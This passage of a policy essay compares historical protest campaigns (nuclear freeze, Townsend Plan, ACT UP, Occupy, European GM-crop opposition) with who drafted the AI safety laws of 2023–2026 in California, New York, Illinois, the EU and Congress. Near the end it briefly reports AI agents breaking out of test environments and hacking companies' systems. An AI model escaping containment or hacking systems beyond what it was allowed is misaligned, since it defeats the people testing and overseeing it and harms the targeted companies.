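The protesters Wittner describes in Western Europe had a narrower demand. They opposed the cruise and Pershing missiles that the United States planned to station there, and many also opposed the Soviet SS-20s already aimed at them. In November 1981 Reagan offered the "zero option", under which neither side would have such missiles. Richard Burt, an assistant secretary of state, joked to one campaigner that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. Thomas Graham, an arms control official, claimed that the administration had made the offer so that Moscow would refuse it and the deployment could go ahead. Other officials denied this.

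Whatever the motive, the offer stayed on record. When Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to negotiate on these missiles separately, Secretary of State George Shultz believed that withdrawing the offer would be "political dynamite". A government may thus adopt a campaign's demand only for show and have to carry it out years later, though in this case that took a new Soviet leader.

*Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) gives more weight to Reagan's own wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which many of his advisers disliked. This fits much of what Wittner found, since protest may have strengthened him against his own officials. George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, claimed that "peace through strength" had worked and that the administration had ignored the freeze campaign. McFarlane's account makes it hard to believe that the administration ignored the campaign. The History News Network's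 *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* quotes Gorbachev crediting antiwar organisations, among others, with shaping his thinking, though he had diplomatic reasons to be generous to them.

The timing weakens the case for the protesters' influence. NuclearBan.US, a disarmament campaign with no reason to belittle protest, claims that American nuclear policy did not change at all between 1981 and 1984, and that the freeze movement nearly died after Reagan's re-election. The first claim goes too far, because Reagan opened talks on long-range weapons in 1982. The second means that the treaty came about three years after the American marches had faded.

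The treaties also differed from what the campaign had asked for. START I, which followed in 1991, went beyond a freeze. According to *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), it made major cuts in long-range warheads and in the missiles and bombers that carry them, whereas earlier agreements had only frozen them. But neither treaty stopped nuclear tests or the production of new weapons. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, claims that the campaign had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. American testing did end in 1992, but the Soviet Union had collapsed by then, which explains the end of testing at least as well as the campaign does.

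### The freeze as a model for AI campaigns

Irreplaceable advertised its October 2026 walkout with a story about the nuclear freeze, in which experts called the freeze naive, a million people filled Central Park, and Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". A month before the walkout, Lovely's article also recommended the freeze as a model for people who want to stop the race to build more powerful AI.

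The dates don't support the simple version of the story. Reagan announced the talks on long-range weapons on May 31, 1982, twelve days before the rally, though earlier campaigning may have hurried him. The Congressional Research Service (1982) observed that his delay in offering a proposal had left a void that freeze supporters tried to fill. The situation at first worsened after the rally. In late 1983, the first new American missiles arrived in Western Europe and the Soviet Union walked out of the negotiations. The INF Treaty came five and a half years after the rally.

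It is easier to defend the more modest claim that, over several years, mass movements in America and Europe made it politically harder for governments to abandon arms control, which helped produce agreements when a willing Soviet leader appeared. This partly supports the idea that mass pressure works, but that pressure included ballot victories in much of the United States, the support of the Democratic Party, and allied governments that feared their own voters. The AI campaigns of 2026 did not exert pressure on that scale.

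Lovely is right that simplicity helped Forsberg's idea spread, but it also made the idea easy to fill with exceptions in the House. The freeze also had an advantage that "Freeze AI" lacks, because the two governments owned the weapons, had been counting each other's missiles for years, and already had treaties and negotiators. Someone would have to design most of that for an AI freeze.

### Comparing the four

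| Campaign | Demand | Who drafted | What the rule dealt with | Who enforced it | What industry or government kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat, 1906 | A warning, mostly about workers | Beveridge, a House committee, officials | Unsafe meat | Agriculture Department | Freedom from the inspection fee |
| Nuclear tests, 1963 | A ban on all tests | Three governments' negotiators | Fallout | Each government, with its own instruments | Underground tests |
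| Clean air, 1970 | A direction | Senators and their staff | Car exhaust and other air pollution | A new agency, with courts and citizens | Weaker rules for old plants, then delays |
| Nuclear freeze, 1983 | A halt, partly worked out | Members of the House | Nothing binding | Nobody | New weapons |

The least specific demands, on meat and clean air, led to the two strongest laws. Whose agreement was needed probably mattered more than how specific the demands were. Congress could regulate meatpackers and carmakers by itself, while a test ban or a nuclear freeze also needed the agreement of the Soviet Union. These cases therefore don't show that vagueness helps.

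The table suggests that when campaigners leave the text to others, the public can benefit more than the campaigners do. The meat law and the test ban dealt with the danger that ordinary people could imagine in their own food, but left out what Sinclair and many of the disarmers cared about most. Clean air is the exception, because the public noticed smog and the drafters wanted to stop it. Muskie and his staff also had a reason to ask for more than the public had specified, while Wadsworth had a reason to ask for less and the 1963 negotiators had a reason to settle for whatever they could sign quickly.

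We can't turn these cases into a success rate. A binding rule followed three of the four campaigns within a few years, but historians write about such campaigns largely because something happened afterwards. Suppose forty twentieth-century campaigns had raised an alarm without drafting a law, and only three got a serious rule. A writer looking for examples would probably still pick those three, and readers might think that such campaigns usually win.

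To estimate the real rate, a researcher would have to list campaigns before looking at their outcomes. William Gamson came closest by studying 53 protest groups, which Meyer describes as representative, but he did not sort them by whether they had a bill.

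## Campaigns that drafted, bargained or blocked

Without such a list, we can at least compare campaigns that took different approaches to drafting policy. In the United States, a pension movement of the 1930s had a precise plan that officials rejected, AIDS activists of the late 1980s went from street protest to redesigning drug trials, and Occupy Wall Street declined to make demands in 2011. In Europe, opponents of genetically modified crops stopped governments from approving them before anyone had written new rules.

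### The Townsend Plan

In 1933 Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, began promoting a federal pension of $200 a month for every American aged 60 or over. He later said he had set the figure so high that nobody was likely to offer more. Recipients would have to stop working and spend the money within the month, which he expected to revive the economy. His supporters had a bill in Congress that would fund the pensions with a 2 per cent tax on business transactions and set up local boards to run them. This detail puts the plan on the top rung of the ladder of specificity.

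*Townsend and Roosevelt* (Mitchell, 2001) reports that supporters formed local Townsend clubs and that the plan attracted millions of followers. *The Townsend Plan*, a history, reports that Townsend delivered petitions with 10 million signatures to Congress in 1936, and that 56 per cent of Americans supported the plan in 1935 surveys. The survey figure is doubtful because scientific polling had barely begun.

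The plan's precision made it easy to criticise. Witte (1935), in *Why The Townsend Old Age Revolving Pension Plan Is Impossible*, calculated that pensions for 10 million people would cost $24 billion a year. That was more than half of the national income and nearly three times what all levels of government collected in taxes. The 2 per cent tax would raise about $8 billion, even if it didn't discourage any business. Townsend's supporters replied that the pensioners' spending would create enough new business to cover the rest. Witte pointed out that each dollar would have to change hands fifty times in a month for that to work.

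Edwin Witte had a stake in criticising Townsend's plan, because he was executive director of the Committee on Economic Security, the five senior officials whom President Franklin Roosevelt had asked in June 1934 to design a pension system. According to Mitchell, he also asked the FBI to investigate Townsend's organisation, but the bureau found nothing to prosecute. Still, Witte's arithmetic was sound, and in August 1935 Congress passed the Social Security Act, which was based on the committee's work.

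Townsend contributed almost nothing to the design of that law. Its old-age insurance based pensions on a worker's past wages, whereas Townsend had proposed the same pension for everyone. In *How Corporate Moderates Created the Social Security Act*, Domhoff traces the insurance to private company pensions and to experts from a network that large corporations helped to fund. The economist J. Douglas Brown, who worked on the committee's old-age staff, described drawing on his research group's contacts in industry and trade unions.

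The movement may still have helped the bill to pass. History News Network's *Creating the “Senior Citizen” Political Identity* calls the movement arguably the major force behind Social Security's old-age pensions. It can't have put pensions on Roosevelt's agenda, because he set up the committee before the Townsend clubs had spread. But in March 1935 he wrote that he expected more serious opposition from "the Dr. Townsends, the Huey Longs" than from former President Herbert Hoover. Long, a senator from Louisiana, had a rival plan to share out wealth. Mitchell reports that Roosevelt's administration was behind a congressional investigation of the movement in 1936, after Social Security had become law.

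The best evidence that the plan had an effect concerns Old Age Assistance, a less famous part of the act. Under the program, states paid pensions to poor elderly people and the federal government matched the money up to $15 a month. It remained the main form of old-age support until the 1950s, according to Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act*. Because states set their own payments, researchers can compare places where the pension movement was strong with places where it was weak.

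Edwin Amenta, Neal Caren and Sheera Joy Olasky did this in *Age for Leisure?* (2005). They followed the states through the 1930s and 1940s and studied a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions, controlling for public opinion to meet objections like Paul Burstein's. They then used a second method to look for combinations of conditions, such as a strong movement and a sympathetic government, that tend to go with a generous policy. With both methods, they found that the movement had directly influenced the results. How much it achieved, and which tactics worked, depended on the political situation in each state.

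So a campaign can lose its bill and still win money for the people it represents. We can't tell from the study how much of that money was due to the $200 proposal and how much to the clubs that backed it. In the drafting model's terms, the famous figure may have raised the smallest pension that voters would accept as action, because $15 or $30 a month looked stingy beside it. But politicians also had millions of organised voters to worry about, and clubs demanding only "decent pensions" might have frightened them as much.

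### ACT UP

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, or ACT UP, began in New York in 1987 and became famous for its street theatre. In 1988, more than 1,000 people protested at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and in 1990 as many protested at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, explains that such protests made officials pay attention but were no use for criticising the details of a drug trial. Activists had also realised that faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve, so they needed to influence how researchers tested drugs.

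ACT UP's Treatment and Data Committee did this work in New York. Most of its leading members had no scientific training. Mark Harrington had studied German art and film and was writing film scripts. He stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Activists typically started with the plan for one trial, then taught themselves the biology and bureaucracy involved. In San Francisco, Brenda Lein took home a foot-high stack of papers about a single drug and read it about ten times before it made sense.

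The activists made mistakes at first. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that Harrington's first lecture to researchers was so inaccurate that Richman would have punished a medical student for it. He later considered Harrington an important contributor. Epstein found that once activists could discuss the science, researchers felt bound by their professional norms to answer the activists' arguments.

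One argument was about who could join a trial. Researchers wanted patients who were as alike as possible, so that any difference in their health would be due to the drug. Terry Sutton, who was trying to save his sight, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for the same infection. The activists pointed out that such strict rules encouraged desperate patients to lie about their medical history or take other drugs in secret, which spoiled the data the rules were supposed to protect. They found allies by joining one side of an argument that doctors were already having. In 1983, Alvan Feinstein, a professor of medicine at Yale, had described it as a choice between "fastidious" trials and "pragmatic" ones that resemble ordinary medical practice.

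As a result, many trials accepted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines. ACT UP members had also proposed a "parallel track", which would give a promising drug to people who couldn't join a trial while the trial was still running. Anthony Fauci, who ran the government's infectious disease institute, endorsed the idea in 1989, and thousands of people soon received the drug ddI through it. In 1992 the FDA adopted rules that let it approve drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, such as a rise in immune cells, if the company kept testing them.

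Drug companies also wanted faster approval, and the Republican administrations of the time favoured lighter regulation, so the activists don't deserve all the credit. AI safety campaigners usually want slower or stricter approval than companies would like, so they can't count on that kind of help.

Researchers also needed patients' cooperation, because a trial fails if too few patients enrol or if they ignore its rules. ACT UP had persuaded researchers that it spoke for patients, and it could bring hundreds of angry people to a researcher's door. By the mid-1990s, treatment activists were full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development, and sat on a national board that supervised AIDS research.

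This success divided the movement. Epstein borrows a distinction between "lay expert" activists, who understood the science, and "lay lay" activists, who didn't. Members resented that white men got meetings with officials and scientists much more easily. Some accused the experts of losing touch with the people they claimed to represent. These tensions contributed to formal splits in several cities. In New York, some leading treatment activists left to form the Treatment Action Group.

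As hopes of a quick cure faded, several of the experts also came closer to supporting the "fastidious" trials they had once attacked, because they badly wanted to know which drugs worked. Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted them. People often change their views as they learn more about a subject, but outsiders can find it hard to tell this from co-optation. Epstein's later book, *Impure Science* (1996), argues that the culture of experts does change the laypeople who engage with it.

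### Occupy Wall Street and Occupy the SEC

Occupy Wall Street set up camp in a park in New York's financial district on September 17, 2011, with the slogan "We are the 99 per cent". Many of its members thought issuing a list of demands would divide them and mean accepting the authority of politicians they distrusted. Police cleared the park after two months.

The camp changed what journalists wrote about, at least for a while. Politico found that uses of the phrase "income inequality" in a large news database rose from about 90 in the week before the occupation to almost 500 in a week in early November. The effect on public opinion is less clear. The Pew Research Center found in December 2011 that 66 per cent of Americans saw strong conflicts between rich and poor, up from 47 per cent in 2009, but a slow recovery from the financial crisis could explain much of that increase.

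Occupy came closest to a quick policy success in New York State, where a temporary surcharge on high incomes was about to expire. Governor Andrew Cuomo had refused to renew it, but in December 2011 he agreed to a new top tax rate. Unions had been campaigning to keep the surcharge since before the occupation, and the state needed the money, so if Occupy made the difference, it did so by helping a proposal that others had already made.

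Meanwhile, Occupy the SEC, a small group that had met through the camp, was drafting a very specific document on the Volcker rule. The group was named after the Securities and Exchange Commission and included lawyers and former employees of Wall Street banks. Congress had ordered the rule in July 2010, more than a year before the occupation, to stop banks with government protection from trading for their own profit. Five agencies had to decide how to distinguish that trading from legitimate business, such as holding securities to sell to customers.

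In February 2012 the group sent the agencies a 325-page comment that went through their draft question by question. The agencies received more than 18,000 comments, most of them copies of a short form letter supporting the rule. Only about 600 were individually written. American agencies have to consider significant comments and explain their response, or a court may overturn the rule. An agency can answer thousands of form letters in one sentence, but it has to address a detailed objection to a particular clause separately.

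When the agencies published the final rule in December 2013, they cited Occupy the SEC more than 200 times in their explanation. Many of these citations were footnotes listing who had taken which side, so the count is weak evidence of influence. The final rule was stricter than the draft on hedging, meaning trades that protect a bank against losses on its other holdings. It no longer let banks justify a trade as a hedge against the general risks of their whole portfolio, a loophole that Occupy the SEC had attacked. But two senators and better-known reform groups had attacked it too, and in 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedges. That loss probably influenced the regulators more than any letter did. The agencies rejected other suggestions from the group, and kept an exemption for a common form of short-term borrowing that it had wanted the rule to cover.

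The regulators read the comment and answered it, but it is hard to identify a clause that resulted from it. The group's expertise was at least as good as ACT UP's, since some members had worked on trading desks. But the regulators didn't need its cooperation, and it could call on few protesters after the camp was gone. The group sued the agencies in 2013 for missing their deadline. Congress exempted most small banks from the rule in 2018, and regulators loosened it for the others over the next two years.

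### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1990s most Europeans had hardly thought about genetically modified (GM) crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted, after years of assurances that beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from it. The admission damaged trust in food regulators, though it was unrelated to GM crops, and the first shipments of GM soybeans arrived from America that same year. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Environmental and consumer groups held small, theatrical protests that drew heavy press coverage, and supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own products.

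Unlike any of the American groups, the campaigners only had to prevent a decision to keep a new GM crop off the market, because nobody could sell one in the European Union without official approval. When national governments voted on an approval, it needed 62 of their 87 weighted votes, so 26 could block it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg, which together had 30 votes, announced that they would block new approvals until there were rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply.

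If governments could not agree, the European Commission, the EU's executive, could approve the crop itself, so governments did not strictly have a veto. The Commission chose not to, probably because several countries had already banned approved crops and it did not want to provoke more bans. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until May 2004.

Blocking a proposal takes less policy design than writing a law because the status quo simply continues if the campaign succeeds. Organic farmers worried about contamination, consumers worried about allergies and environmentalists worried about wild plants could all oppose the same crop approval. To write a law together, they would have had to agree on which crops to allow, what tests to require and who should pay for damage. The obstacles that usually frustrate a movement also help one that wants to block something. In the American suffrage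 campaigns, for instance, supporters had to win at every stage of lawmaking, while opponents could stop a measure at any one of them.

But the blockade did not remove the need to draft rules. The five governments had said what would end it, and the Commission, the other governments and the European Parliament then negotiated rules and adopted them in 2003. Companies had to label any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9 per cent GM material. The Commission had proposed 1 per cent and the Parliament 0.5. Companies also had to keep records of GM products at each stage of the supply chain, because highly refined products such as soya oil contain too little DNA to test. The rules did not require labels on meat, milk or eggs from animals raised on GM feed, so farmers could keep importing large amounts of that feed.

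The campaign therefore influenced the subject of the rules more than their details, as the campaigns for meat inspection and clean air did. Its effect on farming was much larger than one would expect from the labelling rules. In 2018 farmers grew about 100,000 hectares of GM crops in the EU, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Several governments kept voting against approvals after the new rules took effect, and supermarkets had little reason to stock food labelled as GM when their customers didn't want it.

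The blockade also had drawbacks. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delays. A veto also works whether or not the reasons for using it are good. Major scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved crops are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones, so the blockade probably kept out products that were safe to eat.

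### Blocking data centres

The nearest equivalent for AI is local opposition to data centres, which need electricity and often planning permission. *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, a campaigners' account published by In These Times, describes one such fight. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, want to build a computing centre near Ypsilanti, Michigan. After residents protested, a local board voted unanimously in August 2026 for a six-month halt to large electrical construction. The water authority said it would not serve data centres for up to a year, and the city council gave preliminary approval to a 60-day moratorium.

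None of these bodies had to decide what safe AI would look like. The residents, like the opponents of GM crops, could combine different objections, including pollution, nuclear weapons and the fear of becoming a military target. The university has still confirmed that it will build the centre.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. The European blockade covered a market of about 375 million people, and a seed company that could not sell there had no equivalent market to turn to. A data centre developer that can't build in one town can try the next, and most towns would need to refuse before companies ran short of sites. The European governments also blocked the product that worried them. A council that refuses a data centre may reduce the supply of computing power, but it imposes no conditions on the models companies train elsewhere.

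The concessions blockers get for lifting a veto also depend on why they used it. European governments asked for labels because their voters wanted to avoid GM food. A town that bargains with a data centre developer will probably ask for quieter fans, cheaper electricity or protection for its water supply, and has no obvious reason to ask for tests of whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

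### What mattered besides the proposal

| Campaign | Proposal | Main source of leverage | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend Plan | A complete bill | Millions of organised voters | Congress rejected the plan, but states with a strong movement paid better pensions |
| ACT UP | Changes to drug trials and access | Protest, and researchers' need for patients | Wider access to drugs and seats on committees |
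| Occupy Wall Street | None | Public attention | More talk of inequality |
| Occupy the SEC | A 325-page comment | Regulators' duty to respond | Many citations, but few clear changes |
| GM crop opponents | A halt, then labelling | Governments' votes on approvals | Few GM crops, and labelling rules |

These campaigns differed in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of a proposal. But they do show that campaigners can change policy without a full proposal, as opponents of GM crops did mainly by refusing to accept the crops. They also show that a detailed proposal isn't enough by itself, since Occupy the SEC had one and still fell short.

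ACT UP and Occupy the SEC make the most useful comparison because both understood the technical details and had a formal way to reach officials. ACT UP achieved much more, and the clearest difference is that it had leverage, since researchers could not run their trials without patients. Expertise let its members use that leverage to get specific changes. Without expertise, they could have disrupted trials but would have struggled to explain how to run better ones.

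The Townsend movement succeeded partly because it persisted. Its clubs were still pressing politicians years after Congress had rejected their plan, while states were deciding how much to pay. Mitchell cites a historian who thinks this continued pressure also helped move Social Security away from building a large reserve fund and towards paying pensions out of current taxes. Occupy Wall Street had lost its camp long before the agencies finished the Volcker rule. A blockade requires less persistence, since it continues by default as long as enough officials keep saying no.

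AI safety campaigners have some expertise and growing access to legislators, but little that companies need. A company can train a new model without any help from PauseAI's members and, in most places, without a government's permission. It can't easily do without its own researchers. A threat by many of them to leave would come closer to the AIDS patients' leverage than a march would, though patients in a trial are often harder to replace than researchers.

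## Who wrote the AI rules of 2023 to 2026

Legislators, governors' advisers, safety nonprofits and company lobbyists wrote nearly all of the AI rules of 2023 to 2026. Protesters had little say over the wording, and many of the rules already existed when AI protests still drew only a few dozen people.

Officials made some of the important choices early. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that told companies to inform the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California legislator had already borrowed its threshold. The threshold is now in California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Transformer describes AI safety advocates in these years as playing mostly an "inside game", and credits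 their work inside government with parts of Biden's order and of the European Union's AI Act.

### California's veto and its second attempt

In California, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill by supplying the idea, often helping with the text, and lobbying for its passage. Three nonprofits sponsored SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, Economic Security California Action, and Encode. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against a state ballot measure on the use of algorithms in bail decisions, so it is an example of a grassroots group that learned to draft legislation.

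SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt a safety plan before training, build in a way to shut the model down, assess its risks and submit to outside audits, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), an official summary of the bill that replaced it. SB 1047 would also have created a state board to oversee compliance and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

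Companies won changes before the final vote. After criticism from Anthropic and others, Wiener dropped a planned agency and the criminal penalties for lying to the state, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

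Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That can't have been his only objection, because the law he signed a year later places its full duties on even fewer companies. He asked a group of experts to recommend a different approach. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly argued that SB 1047 would harm American AI research. The group's final report in June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, focused mostly on transparency.

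Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing centre. The state senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025, before it contained any safety duties for AI companies. After the report came out, he rewrote the bill around its findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill again, this time with the Secure AI Project, and sent legislators a letter matching the bill's clauses to the report's recommendations one by one.

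Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. The attorney general enforces the law.

SB 53 lacks SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases, its shutdown requirement and its oversight board. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement. Another late change concerned who can update the definition of a large developer. In the sponsors' letter, included in the official summary, the attorney general can update it, but under the amended bill the state's technology department can only recommend updates to the legislature.

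The penalties also shrank. Under SB 1047, a company whose violation caused serious harm could have owed up to 10 per cent of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million if it spent $1 billion. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

California's SB 53 is close to being a symbolic rule. Its sponsors told legislators that its requirements were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily. It does turn a company's published promises into legal duties, but the company writes the promises and can revise them later. The state's justice department expected to need eight people for the work. The law also exempts incident reports from public records law. The public sees only anonymised summaries, so voters usually won't see a report that might have alarmed them.

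Nearly fifty organisations officially supported SB 53, including unions, the Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. PauseAI and Stop AI were not among them. All eight registered opponents were business associations. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the final votes.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It barred companies from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

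Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The law now covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue, replacing a test based on the cost of computing, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Much of the text came from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

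In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul also made her decision days after Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Industry pressure and the order pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

The sponsors did keep some provisions that California's law lacks. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law. The office can write regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That power may be the most important part of the law, because officials can use it to tighten the details without another vote in the legislature. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and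 it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws "at the urging of industry lobbyists". OpenAI and Anthropic testified for it, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The state house passed it 110–0.

The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts in January 2028, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Because the Secure AI Project works in several states, it could argue for audits in Illinois after they were dropped from the California bill it sponsored. Tech Jacks Solutions, a small trade site, reports that the nonprofit negotiated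 amendments alongside Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency.

Under the Illinois law, auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety standards, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, so a company with a weak plan could pass. The law also stops towns and counties from making their own AI rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

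OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's policy work now centred on passing a series of similar state laws. A company that expects to be regulated anyway has good reason to want the same rules everywhere, especially if they mostly require what it already does.

### Europe's law and the experts who filled it in

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and the proposal included no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added them in 2023. Late that year, the governments of France, Germany and Italy, worried about their own AI companies, argued for self-regulation instead. The compromise made the duties binding but reserved the heaviest ones for the most capable models. Parliament had wanted every developer of general-purpose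 models to identify and reduce risks.

Under Article 55 of the Act, a company whose model poses "systemic risk" must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks matter most.

Thirteen independent experts, many of them academics, led the drafting of a Code of Practice to answer those questions. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the 2023 pause letter and the extinction statement. About a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups took part, and the drafters held separate workshops with model developers. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires companies to always assess four risks, including loss of control. It also requires outside evaluation of the most capable models,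 with some exceptions. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show regulators in some other way that it complies with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

So loss of control entered European rules without a mass movement demanding it. The drafters' own concerns better explain its inclusion, since several had worked on the subject for years.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked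 other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), so whether the Act applies to the incidents that frightened voters may depend on a clause few of them have heard of.

### The attempts to block state laws

While states were writing AI rules, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision.

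Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, signed a letter against the ban, and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Child-safety groups, unions, musicians and Encode campaigned against it, as did Steve Bannon and other conservative critics of technology companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, briefly accepted a five-year version with exceptions, then moved to strike it.

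The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the ban. Once it was sure to fail, senators who had supported it had little reason to vote for it, and even Ted Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it. Like the opponents of genetically modified crops in Europe, the ban's opponents only had to agree on what to stop. Many of them cared mainly about children, artists or the powers of the states, but by protecting state laws in general, they also left states free to pass SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

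Supporters of a federal override tried again in late 2025 to get one into the annual defence bill, but failed. Trump then signed an executive order that December, which created a group of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave alone child-safety rules and most local decisions about data centres. Even an administration hostile to AI regulation was therefore reluctant to attack the rules voters cared about most. The order could not by itself repeal any state law, and states kept passing AI laws in 2026.

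Meanwhile, the industry was spending heavily on elections. Leading the Future, the pro-AI political network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political committees, but Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. In These Times puts total spending by technology companies and their executives on the 2026 midterm elections in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The threat of such spending could influence how legislators draft bills even if it changed no election results, though nobody has measured how much it did.

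### Licensing without a licensing law

The federal government took its strongest action against an AI company through export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, and not through a new law or in response to a campaign. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

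If that is right, the United States acquired one of the strictest types of AI rule without legislators debating who needs a licence or what a company must prove. The public also can't check how officials decide. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

### The bills that followed the hacking

In September 2026, the public learned of AI agents hacking companies, and politicians responded within days. Their bills differed widely.

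On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The same day, another House Democrat and a House Republican introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely. Legislators who wanted to respond to the news could thus support anything from a ban to voluntary guidelines.

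Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would impose up to 20 years in prison on people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" on companies. A new cabinet-level department would write the safety rules needed to end the pause. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing advanced systems to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

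Part of the bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, wording close to that of MIRI's draft treaty. The sponsors' staff may have borrowed from it, though similar phrases were common by then. The other part covers systems that match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A lawyer could argue that some models already on sale meet that test, and the new department would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Even a bill with detailed penalties can let an agency that doesn't exist yet make the largest choice, which is what systems to ban.

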